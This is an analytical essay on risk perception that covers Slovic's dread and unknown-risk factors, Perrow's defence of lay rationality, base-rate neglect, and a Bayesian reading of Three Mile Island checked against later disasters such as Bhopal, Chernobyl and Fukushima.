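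Many of the scales gave nearly the same information. People who rated a risk as voluntary typically also rated it as well known and controllable. The researchers used factor analysis to find out how many separate things the scales were measuring. This statistical method finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together and replaces each group with a single score, called a factor. Similarly, customers' arm length, leg length and height mostly vary together, so a tailor could summarize them as "size". A scale "loads" on a factor if the two are strongly correlated.

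Nine scales reduced to two factors, and later studies with longer lists of hazards and scales produced a similar pair. By the time of Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), the group had a map of 81 hazards based on 18 characteristics. Its two factors were:

- **Dread risk**, which combines lack of control, feelings of dread, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Involuntary risks and threats to future generations also load on it.
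- **Unknown risk**, which combines harms that people can't observe, that the people exposed don't know about, that science understands poorly, that are new, and that take a long time to appear.

Nuclear power scored high on both dread and unknown risk. Microwave ovens were fairly high on unknown risk but aroused little dread, and bicycles were low on both. Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

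Of the two factors, dread, which Perrow took up in 1984, better predicted what lay people wanted. Slovic and colleagues reported that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted the risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Experts' risk ratings were much less closely related to either factor.

Which characteristics make up each factor depends somewhat on what people are rating. In the original study of 30 items, control and voluntariness grouped mainly with knowledge of the risk, but in the larger studies they grouped with dread. The factors are therefore convenient summaries of the answers to a particular questionnaire, not two separate faculties in the mind.

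### An accident as a warning

Slovic and his colleagues doubted that raising the number of deaths to a power, such as the 1.2 in the earlier example, could predict how society would react to an accident. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths and, by their account, probably few if any later cancers, but it did enormous damage to the nuclear industry. No exponent can explain that damage, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

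Their explanation was that an accident also gives people information about what else may happen. In 1987 Slovic called this its "signal" value. A train wreck can kill many people without changing anyone's view of railways, because the system is familiar. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory may suggest that the people in charge don't understand the technology and that something much worse could follow. The reaction then spreads well beyond the victims, to other plants, other companies and the agencies that regulate them. The signal is strongest for hazards that score high on both dread and unknown risk.

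This can be sound reasoning. Suppose that before Three Mile Island someone was 90% confident in Rasmussen's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but allowed a 10% chance that the true rate was one in 1,000. One melt in the industry's first 500 reactor-years should raise that 10% to about 58%. The person should now expect core melts about four times as often as before, even though nobody died in the accident. One more train wreck would hardly change an estimate based on thousands of earlier wrecks.

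But people can draw opposite conclusions from the same accident. Slovic and colleagues noted that some people took Three Mile Island as proof that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others thought it confirmed that the safety systems and containment worked. The size of the public reaction also depends on news coverage and politics, so it is a poor measure of how much an accident should change anyone's estimate of the risk.

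### Errors on both sides

The same psychologists had plenty of evidence that lay people misjudge facts. In one set of studies, students and League members estimated how often people in the United States die from each of 41 causes. They usually knew which causes were the most and least common, but overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. They thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many.

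The researchers attributed much of this to the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge an event to be common if they can easily remember or imagine examples. Newspapers may make it worse. Two American papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The public's estimates closely followed the coverage, but the researchers cautioned that public concerns also influence what newspapers print.

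Availability makes it harder to reassure the public. An engineer might explain every way that radioactive waste could leak from a salt bed and show that each is improbable, but a listener may mainly conclude that there are more ways for it to leak than they had realized.

Experts make related mistakes when they have to go beyond their data. In one experiment, researchers showed some people a full fault tree for a car that won't start, and showed others a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Those who saw the shorter tree should have assigned the missing causes to "all other problems". Judging by the answers from people who saw the full tree, that category should have received about 47% of the failures, but ordinary respondents gave it only 14%. Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, gave it about 22% when they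 should have given it 44%.

This is direct evidence for a weakness in the method Rasmussen's team used. Analysts who have a neat diagram in front of them may underestimate what it leaves out, even in a machine they repair every day. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it.

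Slovic and his colleagues therefore did not think fear of nuclear power was irrational. The public knew that experts disagreed, and remembered that experts had been wrong before, for instance when doctors irradiated enlarged tonsils or officials let people watch atomic bomb tests at close range. The researchers also admitted that how easily people could recall or imagine accidents could be exaggerating the fear. Their evidence did not show whether the public or the experts estimated the risk more accurately.

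### How far the surveys can be trusted

The lay samples were small and local, and League members, students and club members in a university town are not a cross-section of Americans. The expert sample was even smaller, with only 15 people, so each accounted for almost 7% of the experts' average, and nobody could be a specialist in all 30 items. The contrast between the groups is probably too large to be an accident of sampling, but a precise rank such as "twentieth" deserves little weight.

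Answers also depend on the wording of the question. When people estimated how many out of every 100,000 influenza patients die, their average answer was 393. Other people were told that 80 million Americans catch influenza each year and estimated the total deaths, and their answer worked out to 6 per 100,000. Cancer, heart attacks and strokes still came near the top in every version of the question, so the order of the hazards seems more reliable than the numbers, which is another reason not to take the estimates for a disastrous nuclear year too literally.

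A more serious problem is that most of the results describe averages. Four measures (estimated deaths in an average year, the multiplier for a disastrous year, dread and the chance that a mishap is fatal) predicted the League members' and students' average risk ratings with a correlation of 0.95, accounting for about 90% of the variation between hazards. But averaging removes most of the disagreement between people, so ratings of 20 and 80 become a single rating of 50. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, later argued that the usual factors explain only about a fifth of the variation in individuals' ratings. Both figures can be right, because a group's average rating of a hazard is easier to predict than one person's.

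Slovic and his colleagues at Decision Research acknowledged some of this. They cited a study that sorted people into four types, including one that consistently saw beneficial activities as safe and another that recognized that an activity could be both risky and highly beneficial. They also noted that other methods produced different maps of how people perceive risk. When people judged which hazards were alike, they grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although it was rated very differently on the researchers' scales. The researchers concluded that there is no universal map.

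Even a perfect survey could not show whether people are right to weigh what they do. Some of the characteristics are easy to defend as reasons for caution. Safety estimates for a new technology are less certain, and people who bear a risk but get none of the benefits have a legitimate complaint. Dread is harder to defend by itself, because saying that people consider nuclear power risky because they dread it is nearly circular. Whether dread is a good reason for caution depends on where it comes from. Someone who dreads reactors because an accident could make a region uninhabitable has a reason that an engineer can examine. Slovic and his colleagues suspected that some of the dread came instead from the association with nuclear weapons, which is not evidence about how often reactors fail. A respondent could give the same answer on the dread scale for either reason.

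## Perrow's three kinds of rationality, 1984

The Decision Research surveys showed that the public's fear of nuclear power followed a pattern, but Slovic and his colleagues did not say that the public was right. In the last chapter of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow used their results to argue that ordinary people judge dangerous technologies by a rationality of their own, and that experts were wrong to treat it as a defective version of theirs.

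Perrow named three kinds of rationality, as Ohio University quotes him. Absolute rationality compares options by calculated costs, benefits and probabilities, and he said that mainly economists and engineers enjoy it. Bounded, or limited, rationality works with little attention and knowledge, and relies on shortcuts that usually work but sometimes mislead. Social and cultural rationality, which is "what most of us live by", also takes account of community, fairness, control, future generations and how far institutions deserve trust. Summaries of the book sometimes reduce the three to a contrast between the "pure" rationality of experts and the "bounded" rationality of everyone else.

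If social rationality is a distinct third kind, as Perrow argues, people could know all the numbers and still have good reasons to object. A summary that includes only two kinds misses this point. If the public had only a bounded version of economists' rationality, every disagreement would result from a lay mistake, and the remedy would be to educate people or leave the decision to experts.

### What Perrow held against risk assessors

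Perrow thought that most risk assessors looked only at "dollars and bodies", according to the extracts in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*. Two of his examples came from the car industry. Ford decided not to protect the fuel tank of its Pinto, and General Motors rejected its engineers' warning that the Corvair would flip over without a $15 stabilizing bar.

The Corvair is an odd example to use against cost-benefit analysis. If the bar had saved one life for every 100,000 cars, it would have cost $1.5 million per life, and any company that valued its customers' lives at more than that should have fitted it. The example better supports a different complaint, that whoever does the calculation chooses what to include. A company can count the price of the bar and its own likely legal bills but leave out most of the harm a death does to the family.

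He also borrowed an example from Baruch Fischhoff, one of the Decision Research psychologists. Suppose a government moves $100 million from rich households to poor ones and spends $5 million on administration. A standard analysis records only a $5 million loss, because the transfer doesn't raise total wealth, even though its purpose was to help the poor. An analyst could fix this by giving more weight to a dollar in a poor household, but somebody would have to choose the weight. Accounting data can't determine it, just as accident statistics can't determine how much worse it is for people to die together.

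Risk assessors since Starr had separated voluntary from involuntary risks. Perrow thought this missed who profits. A skier accepts some danger for her own pleasure, while a company that lets chemical waste leach into the ground imposes a danger on its neighbours, makes money from it and could reduce it. He also thought it confused choice with control. He called a risk active if the person exposed has some control over it, and passive if they have none. His examples fit in a table:

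| | Active: some control | Passive: no control |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Skiing, parachuting | A holiday flight, a crowded stadium |
| Hardly chosen | Driving to work | Chemical waste, a failing dam |

Perrow believed that people object mainly to passive risks, where they have no control over the danger, even if they chose the activity. Many people have little choice about driving to work, but they control the car. Airline passengers choose their holiday but have no control over the aircraft. Perrow argued that markets give some protection against active risks, though imperfect, because a skier can pay for better bindings. Passengers can't shop for a better air traffic controller, so he concluded that the government has to intervene.

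This distinction is useful, but people can feel in control without being safe. Skill does little to protect a driver from a drunk coming the other way. Perrow saw that active risks can be deceptive. When ski equipment and slopes improved, resorts advertised to beginners, who had more accidents and ran into the experts. If the danger to each skier halves while the number of skiers doubles, the number of injuries stays the same, and finding out whether this has happened requires a count of skiers.

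Perrow next criticized risk assessors for comparing industrial hazards with smoking, which they treated as a free choice like hang-gliding. A smoker himself, he pointed out that every American field ration in the Second World War came with five cigarettes per meal, that airlines used to hand them out free, and that government subsidies to tobacco farmers far exceeded spending on warnings and research. He concluded that nobody should compare a smoker's addiction with what industry must spend to prevent brown lung disease, an illness of textile workers. He was right that smokers had chosen less freely than the comparison assumed. But this makes deaths from smoking a stronger reason for government action on tobacco, and they are still relevant to deciding where to spend money on saving lives.

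Perrow also accused people who praised risk-taking of meaning only corporate and military risks. He said they complained that the public had lost its nerve over new technology, yet were themselves timid about social experiments. He listed some that liberals and the left had proposed, including a guaranteed income, investment in poor city districts, heroin maintenance programmes to reduce crime, and unilateral nuclear disarmament. He admitted that the list might seem fanciful. The criticism is effective against particular people, but it is hardly an objection to risk assessment, because an analyst can estimate the costs and benefits of a heroin programme as easily as those of a dam. Unilateral disarmament was also a strange choice for someone so worried about catastrophic potential, since its opponents thought it could lead to war.

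According to the *Columbia Journal* reviewer, American investors in genetic engineering warned that strict safety rules would hand the market to Japan. Perrow replied that the public would get the same benefits from Japanese products, and that the lower risk of disaster would outweigh the companies' losses. But the risk falls only if the Japanese laboratories are at least as careful, because an organism that escaped in Japan might spread to other countries.

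Reviewers who liked the book were uneasy about this part. In *Beyond Body Counts*, a May 1984 review, Kelman found the discussion of risk assessment "oversimplified if at times insightful". He taught public policy at Harvard and said he knew something about this part of the book. The *Columbia Journal* reviewer thought Perrow's own economics "vague and superficial". Perrow had written that the economic disruption from giving up nuclear power would be serious but might be better than an accident that contaminated a populated area. That is probably true if the accident is certain, but nobody can tell whether it is true of the actual choice without knowing how likely the accident is and how much the disruption would cost.

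Perrow allowed that the assessors' narrow focus did not always serve the interests of elites, though he thought it did so "all too frequently". A conscientious analyst could also repair most of the omissions he listed by reporting who profits, who is exposed and how much control they have.

### Why people seem to ignore the base rate

Some risk assessors had begun to draw on the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists who studied how people judge probabilities. Perrow criticized the evidence harshly, saying it came largely from unmotivated undergraduates taking shortcuts through unrealistic problems. But he thought it supported a conclusion the researchers hadn't intended, that the context in which people place a problem matters more than how well they calculate.

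His main example was the base rate, which is how common something is in general, apart from the details of a particular case. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky told subjects that psychologists had interviewed a group of engineers and lawyers and written a short description of each person. Some subjects heard that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. All of them then read about Jack, who was careful and conservative, took no interest in politics, and liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles. They judged how likely he was to be an engineer.

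Suppose the description fits an engineer four times as well as a lawyer. Then Jack is about 63% likely to be an engineer if 30 of the 100 people are engineers, and about 90% likely if 70 are. The subjects gave nearly the same answer either way. With no description, they used the base rate correctly. When a description of another man contained nothing relevant to his job, they put the chance that he was an engineer at about half, again ignoring the base rate.

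Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge by resemblance and forget how common engineers are. Perrow thought the subjects were responding sensibly to the experimenter. People assume they were given a description for a reason, so they look for meaning in it and find some. On his reading, the subjects could use base rates but took the description as a hint that this problem called for something else.

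Later experiments support him to a fair extent. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, had subjects draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, so that they could see the selection was random. These subjects used the base rate much more. Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1991), in *Base Rates, Representativeness, and the Logic of Conversation*, got a similar effect by telling subjects that a computer had assembled the description at random. In both studies, people paid less attention to the description when they had no reason to suppose that a psychologist was trying to tell them something.

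But his explanation doesn't cover every case. In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people tested, about 50 healthy people and the one who is ill would test positive, so the chance is about 2%. The most common answer was 95%, and only 11 of the 60 got it right. No character sketch misled them, and interpreting tests was part of their job. So people do neglect base rates, though less universally than the early experiments suggested.

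Perrow saw the value of base rates. When an article reported that half of the miners killed in accidents had less than a year's experience, he objected that the figure was meaningless without the proportion of all miners who were that inexperienced. But he wanted to explain why sensible people sometimes set the base rate aside. He said much the same about the operators in his accident histories, whose decisions were reasonable for the situation they thought they were in. An operator who believes that a set of readings can only come from a small pipe break will do what a small pipe break requires, and won't think to check that interpretation because they hardly noticed choosing it.

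### What the public could learn from Three Mile Island

Many experts thought that people frightened by Three Mile Island were letting one vivid event outweigh the base rate, which was hundreds of reactor-years without a serious accident. Perrow replied that the public had made an efficient inference. If experts say that something will happen once in 300 years and it happens almost immediately, it may be the one time, or it may be "the first one of many, many times". He argued that it makes sense to suspect the experts because they have been wrong before.

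The arithmetic shows that this inference was good. The person in the earlier example was initially 90% confident in Rasmussen's rate and 10% confident in a rate of one core melt per 1,000 reactor-years. One melt in the industry's first 500 reactor-years raised the 10% to about 58%.

At Rasmussen's rate, the expected number of core melts in that time is 500 ÷ 20,000, or 0.025. At the higher rate it is 0.5. If core melts happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of exactly one is *m* × e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number and e is about 2.718. That chance is 2.4% at Rasmussen's rate and 30% at the higher one.

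Next, multiply each chance by how strongly the person believed in that rate beforehand. For Rasmussen's rate this gives 0.9 × 0.024, or about 0.022. For the higher rate it gives 0.1 × 0.30, or about 0.030. The higher rate therefore accounts for 0.030 out of a total of 0.052, or about 58%. (Someone who knew only that there had been at least one core melt would use 2.5% and 39% instead, and would reach 64%.)

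The answer depends heavily on where the person started:

| Confidence in the higher rate before | Confidence after one core melt | Expected frequency of core melts after, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 1% | 11% | 1 in 6,400 |
| 10% | 58% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 50% | 93% | 1 in 1,100 |

In every row, the accident multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by about 12. An engineer who had been 99.9% sure of Rasmussen's figure could update correctly after Three Mile Island and still think the accident was probably bad luck. Two people could therefore disagree after the accident without either making a mistake in reasoning, because they had started with different levels of confidence in the figure. The Lewis review had already found that Rasmussen's study greatly understated its uncertainties, which makes 99.9% confidence very hard to defend and favours the public's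 side of the disagreement.

Most of those 500 reactor-years came from smaller plants, but this hardly matters. If we count only the 35 or so from reactors as large as Three Mile Island's, the person who began at 10% ends at 68%.

The same method also limits how alarmed people should have been. Suppose the alternative to Rasmussen's figure was one core melt in 100 reactor-years. The industry should then have had about five by 1979, but it had only one, which counts against such a high rate. Someone who gave that rate a 10% probability before the accident should have raised that probability only to about 13%. A person who ignored the uneventful years would be making the mistake that Kahneman and Tversky described.

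A higher rate of core melts also does not mean an equally higher rate of deaths. The core at Three Mile Island melted but the containment held, so anyone who counts the accident as evidence of how often cores melt should also count it as evidence of how often melts kill people, though one success is weak evidence.

The regulator soon came closer to the public's view. In April 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island before 2005 at 50% or more, which the *Columbia Journal* reviewer cited as a sign that Perrow's view was "no longer heresy". With about 100 reactors running for 20 years, a 50% chance corresponds to one such accident in roughly 2,900 reactor-years. That rate is nearly seven times Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 for core melts, and it is closer to the suspicious citizen's 1 in 1,700 than to Rasmussen's figure.

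Perrow said that the theorist of bounded rationality denies that the public's conclusion about nuclear power is irrational, but does not side with the public. He needed his third kind of rationality to show that the public was right.

### The expert who poses the wrong problem

Perrow saw a benefit in the limits of human reasoning, which most writers on the subject treat as a misfortune. He told his quantitative colleagues that he "didn't count", meaning that he was bad at counting, but that he could picture things in three dimensions. A person who counts and a person who visualizes need each other, because neither knows which problem will come up next. He thought this was a stronger basis for social life than the usual example of two people moving a rock that neither could move alone, where any partner will do and the two can part afterward.

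These differences also affect how people define a problem. Someone who is good with numbers compares coal and nuclear power by their deaths per megawatt so far, and judges the risks of genetic engineering by how many experiments have gone by without an accident. Perrow asked instead what the worst accident would do to a community and its land. He was interested in "potential consequences, not observed ones".

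Perrow jokingly defined an expert as someone who solves problems faster and better than other people but is also more likely to pose the wrong one, because experts reshape problems to suit their methods. The definition explains how highly competent analysts can spend three years estimating the probability of an accident when the people downwind want to know why anyone is allowed to expose them to the risk.

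Perrow, himself an expert in sociology, conceded that his own way of framing a problem prejudged the answer just as much. Kelman made nearly the same criticism of the whole book, arguing that a specialist who applies the methods of one field to another may produce an account no more complete than the one he set out to replace. Kelman wondered whether further experience with reactors would make their interactions less surprising, and whether engineers could separate the core from the parts of the plant where things go wrong. He doubted that either he or Perrow could answer these engineering questions.

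The argument from different abilities supports a division of labour. Economists have reason to listen to people who ask about communities and grandchildren, and those people have equal reason to listen to economists' estimates of deaths from coal smoke, but the argument can't show that one side's way of posing the problem should prevail.

### Thick description and system accidents

Perrow wanted to show that the public's way of posing the problem suited some technologies better than the experts'. He borrowed the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description of a wink records only that an eyelid closed, which is also true of a twitch. A thick description includes what the wink meant to the people in the room.

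Perrow considered annual deaths a thin description of a hazard and the surveys' dread factor a thick one. A thin description is precise, consistent and free of values, and it works for component failure accidents. A thick description includes people's values, their ties to one another, the ambiguity of experience and doubts about human-made systems. He said a thick description reflects the nature of system accidents, because nobody can foresee or recognize how the failures will interact. If he was right, people who dread a technology have noticed that it is complex and tightly coupled, though they lack those terms for it.

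Nuclear power fits, since it was near the bad end of every scale in the surveys and Perrow placed it in the corner of his chart where system accidents happen. But other cases in his classification fit less well. He counted the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State and the dioxin release at Seveso in Italy as component failure accidents. The companies understood the causes of both, yet both were the kind of invisible, involuntary poisoning that people dread. Space missions, by contrast, are extremely complex and tightly coupled, but few people dread them, because an accident usually kills only the crew.

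The match also has a simpler explanation. Reactors could rank high with both the public and Perrow just because their worst accident would be so bad. One of the nine scales in the original survey asked whether a hazard kills people in large numbers, and Perrow was most worried about systems that could. None of the scales asked about hidden interactions or a lack of slack. Showing that dread tracks complexity and coupling would require comparing technologies whose worst accidents are about equally large, to see whether people dread the complex ones more. Perrow didn't do this, so the match is suggestive at best.

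### Information, values and the right to decide

Perrow's defence of the public combines three claims that he did not clearly separate. He held that public dread contains information about how dangerous a technology is, and that it expresses values which deserve weight in decisions about the technology. He also wrote as if the people exposed to a technology had a right to decide about it. Each claim could be true even if the others were false, and each needs a different kind of support.

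The claim about information is the easiest to test, because accidents can support or refute it. Kelman thought that Perrow and the defenders of nuclear power disagreed more about how likely a meltdown was than about how bad it would be. If so, much of Perrow's case depends on this claim. The inference from Three Mile Island and the public's memory of earlier expert mistakes both support it. But fear is informative only if its source is connected to the danger and experts haven't already taken that source into account. Once a regulator has raised its risk estimate because of an accident, the public's alarm about the same accident is no reason to raise it again. Fear that comes from associating nuclear power with nuclear weapons is no reason to raise it either.

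Perrow had some reason to agree. He called intuitions an especially unfortunate kind of shortcut because people can't inspect the reasons behind their intuitions and fiercely defend those intuitions against contrary evidence. By that standard, a politician facing strong public fear should ask people what they are afraid of and then find out whether it could happen.

Perrow's claim about values is the strongest part of his case because it doesn't depend on the probabilities. People who agree on every number can still prefer different technologies, and no later technical discovery will show that one of them was wrong. Cost-benefit analysts therefore can't dismiss the claim as a factual mistake.

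Perrow's argument leaves open how much weight these values should get. The *Columbia Journal* reviewer compared Perrow with Thomas McGarity, a law professor who argued that people regard some things, such as their votes, as not for sale. McGarity said he would ask more to sell an arm than would compensate him for losing one in an accident, because selling it would also make him a person who had sold his arm. Likewise, a payment that would fairly compensate a town after a disaster may be too small to buy its agreement beforehand. But McGarity also warned that pursuing environmental goals without limit would be enormously expensive, and that nobody could keep cost out of the argument. Perrow did not indicate how many extra deaths from coal he would accept to avoid a given chance of losing a town. Anyone who acts on his values has to choose a number, at least implicitly.

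### Fears that are mistaken

Perrow pushed the claim about values furthest when he wrote that a technology which raises "even unreasonable, mistaken fears is to be avoided", because such fears are still real. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later took nearly the opposite view of mistaken fears.

Perrow imagined the public complaining that experts were leaving out the "psychic costs" of living in fear. The complaint has some merit, because fear is unpleasant whether or not the danger exists. If a million people near a reactor would each pay $50 a year to be rid of the worry, their fear is a loss of $50 million a year. But an economist can add that $50 million to the other costs, so this is an argument for a fuller cost-benefit analysis. The addition might change a close decision, though not one in which the benefits were worth billions.

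Perrow's sentence goes further and makes fear a sufficient reason to avoid the technology, which can't be right. Suppose a vaccine saved 500 children a year and caused one death, but a false rumour persuaded two million parents that it was poisonous. Their fear would be as real as anyone's, but if the government withdrew the vaccine to spare them, about 499 more children would die every year. Withdrawing it wouldn't even reliably reduce fear, because parents who understand the disease would have good reason to be frightened.

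The rule would also reward anyone who could spread alarm. A coal company could block a reactor, or a reactor company a dam, by frightening the neighbours with a story that both sides knew to be false. It also doesn't account for the fact that a mistaken fear sometimes has a cheaper remedy. Honest information can't make a dangerous reactor safe, but it might relieve the parents if the fear is mistaken, though the surveys suggest that reassurance often fails.

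A defender could say that Perrow was writing about technologies with catastrophic potential, not about vaccines. That answers the vaccine example but changes his principle, because the main reason against a technology is then its catastrophic potential, and mistaken fear adds only the unpleasantness of being afraid. On this reading, fear could decide between two ways of generating electricity that were otherwise about equally good, which is a reasonable claim but much weaker than the one he made.

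### Who gets to decide

If people have a right to decide about the dangers they live with, it matters less whether they reason well. A patient may refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends, even if her fear of anaesthetics is unfounded. Perrow complained that some risk assessors wanted to involve the public only on the assessors' own terms. In the closing passage of *Normal Accidents*, as quoted by the internet research group CAIDA, he said that elites had built these dangerous systems, so people could change or abandon them.

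The claim is persuasive for passive risks. As Lederberg had complained, people near a reactor can't protect themselves individually, so a collective decision is the only control they could have. If nobody consulted them, they still have a grievance even if the estimate of the risk is correct.

But a reactor is unlike an operation, because nobody can refuse it only for herself. If every neighbour has a veto, one frightened person can stop a plant that thousands want. If a majority decides, the minority has to live with a danger it voted against, which is what Perrow objected to. The outcome also depends on who may vote. A ballot within ten miles of the site would include the people in most danger from an accident, but leave out most of the customers and everyone downwind of the coal plant that would run if the reactor were rejected. Future generations can't vote, although Perrow expected them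 to be the largest group of victims.

If the public has a right to decide, it can also decide against Perrow's advice. The public he defended did not all agree, as the Active Club's milder view of nuclear power had shown. A town could study the same accidents, weigh jobs and electricity against its fear, and vote to keep its reactor. If Perrow then told the residents that they had misjudged the danger, he would be an expert correcting the public.

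## Which technologies Perrow would abandon, and the record since 1984

Perrow did have advice for the public, and he drew it as a chart. The horizontal axis was a technology's "net catastrophic potential", which combined its potential for system accidents with its potential for ordinary component failures. The vertical axis was the cost of the alternatives. Curves divided the chart into three regions, each with its own verdict. Ohio University lists what he placed in them:

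| Verdict | Position on the chart | Perrow's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High catastrophic potential, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | Less catastrophic potential, or costlier alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low catastrophic potential, expensive alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, highways |

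In his later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow wrote that instead of abandoning the worst systems, their owners could scale them back sharply or redesign them completely to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

Perrow was hostile to cost-benefit analysis, but he was making a cost-benefit judgement here. A technology just inside the "abandon" region would move into "restrict" if its alternatives became expensive enough, even if it stayed just as dangerous. The curve therefore represents a trade-off between danger and cost. Perrow's weights set him apart. He ignored deaths among operators, cared most about bystanders and future generations, and refused to put a price on a life. He also admitted that his balancing was "impressionistic", as the *Columbia Journal* reviewer noted. The chart has no units, so readers can't use it to work out how much danger he would accept to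 avoid a given cost.

Perrow came to fear global warming more than reactors. In his view, this raised the cost of the alternatives to nuclear power, which moves nuclear power up the chart and away from "abandon".

### Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima

The first big test came in December 1984, within a year of the book's publication, when a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, over the surrounding streets at night. MIT OpenCourseWare's *System Safety Introduction* gives a conservative estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 deaths and 200,000 injuries. According to Ohio University, perhaps 8,000 more people died later.

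Perrow had put chemical plants among the systems to tolerate. He expected their accidents to kill bystanders "in the hundreds, normally", and past accidents seemed to support this. According to *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, the deadliest explosion he cited, at an I.G. Farben plant in Germany in 1921, killed 550 people, and he thought petrochemical plants had added very little to human suffering. But he had judged what chemical plants could do from what they had done so far, which was the kind of reasoning he criticized in other experts.

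The events at Bhopal otherwise fit his account of safety devices quite well. The *Columbia Journal* reviewer describes a scrubber that should have neutralized the gas but couldn't handle the pressure, and a water curtain that reached 100 feet while the gas floated about 30 feet higher. The plant had buses for evacuating the neighbours, but everybody forgot them.

"Tolerate and improve" is still defensible for the chemical industry as a whole, because replacing it would be expensive. But "chemical plants" is far too broad a category for the chart. Manufacturers can make the pesticide without stockpiling methyl isocyanate, so there was a fairly cheap alternative to storing tons of it beside a crowded city. Perrow would probably have condemned that storage tank if he had plotted it separately.

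Perrow's prediction about reactors was more accurate. In 1984 he attributed the scarcity of catastrophic nuclear accidents to the industry's youth and predicted more. On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. The reactor was unstable at low power, and they had disabled some of its safety systems. It exploded, and it had no Western-style containment building. About 30 people died within months. Later deaths can only be estimated, because a few thousand extra cancers can't be detected among the millions that occur anyway. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the most exposed people. *Estimates of the cancer burden in Europe from radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl accident* (Cardis et al., 2006)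 put the figure for the whole continent at about 16,000 by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000. The Soviet authorities and their successors moved some 350,000 people from their homes.

At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators and wiring, and three reactors melted down. The designers had expected a wave of at most 10.5 feet and set the plant on a 13-foot cliff. The wave was between 30 and 46 feet, according to Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima, risk, and probability*. Around 150,000 people left the area. Officials in Fukushima prefecture have since attributed about 2,300 deaths to the upheaval, mostly among old and sick people. The radiation has caused few identifiable deaths.

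Fukushima supports Perrow's verdict on nuclear power better than it supports his theory. A flood that disables every backup at once is a common-cause failure, and people had warned of this one. Perrow's own article mentions a Japanese engineering group that warned of tsunamis in 2002, a member of parliament who raised the matter with the company at least 20 times in 2003, and a seismologist who resigned from a safety board in 2006. Perrow thought that protecting the generators would have reduced profits only trivially. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre and faced a wave of about the same size, but it shut down safely because its owner had built it on higher ground. Perrow (2011) nevertheless wrote in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* that some systems are "just too dangerous to exist", whatever anyone does to make them safe. That claim is hard to reconcile with an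 accident that a higher site would have prevented.

A March 2000 review in *Technology Review* claimed that Bhopal, Chernobyl and other disasters had borne out Perrow's warnings "perfectly". Perrow drew a more careful conclusion in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), his book on American disasters. According to *Risky business* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he concluded that well-run organizations, better priorities and stricter regulation could have prevented most of those disasters or greatly reduced the harm. He didn't expect organizations to perform that well, so he advised reducing the size of the targets to limit the damage from inevitable failures. That advice seems to me a better lesson from Bhopal than anything on the 1984 chart.

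The accidents also allow a better check on the experts' estimates. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with three core-melt accidents (counting Fukushima's three reactors as one). That is about one accident per 4,800 reactor-years, roughly four times Rasmussen's estimate of one in 20,000, but little more than a third of the rate that the suspicious citizen in the earlier example expected after Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's figure is still just inside the 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 23,000. Pooling the world's reactors is crude, because Rasmussen wasn't describing Soviet designs. In the United States, the regulator gave an even chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island by 2005, and none happened.

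### Gene splicing and dams

Perrow wanted to restrict recombinant DNA research, in which scientists cut genes from one organism and insert them into another. Researchers had already restricted some of this work themselves. In the early 1970s the microbiologist Robert Pollack called the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg to warn that a hybrid organism might infect people. Berg was angry at first, then worried. Scientists agreed to pause some experiments, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to discuss safeguards. The US government attached safety rules to its research funding in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

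No known epidemic has come from this work in half a century, although the dispute over whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident shows how quickly that record could change. We can't tell from the record whether the danger was always small or the precautions worked. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse asked this question about five kinds of risk, including gene splicing and reactors. They had assumed the United States had botched the regulation of risky technologies but found "a surprisingly intelligent process", as The Scientist quotes them. Starting with strict rules and loosening them after testing is close to what Perrow meant by "restrict", and in this case it seems to have had few drawbacks.

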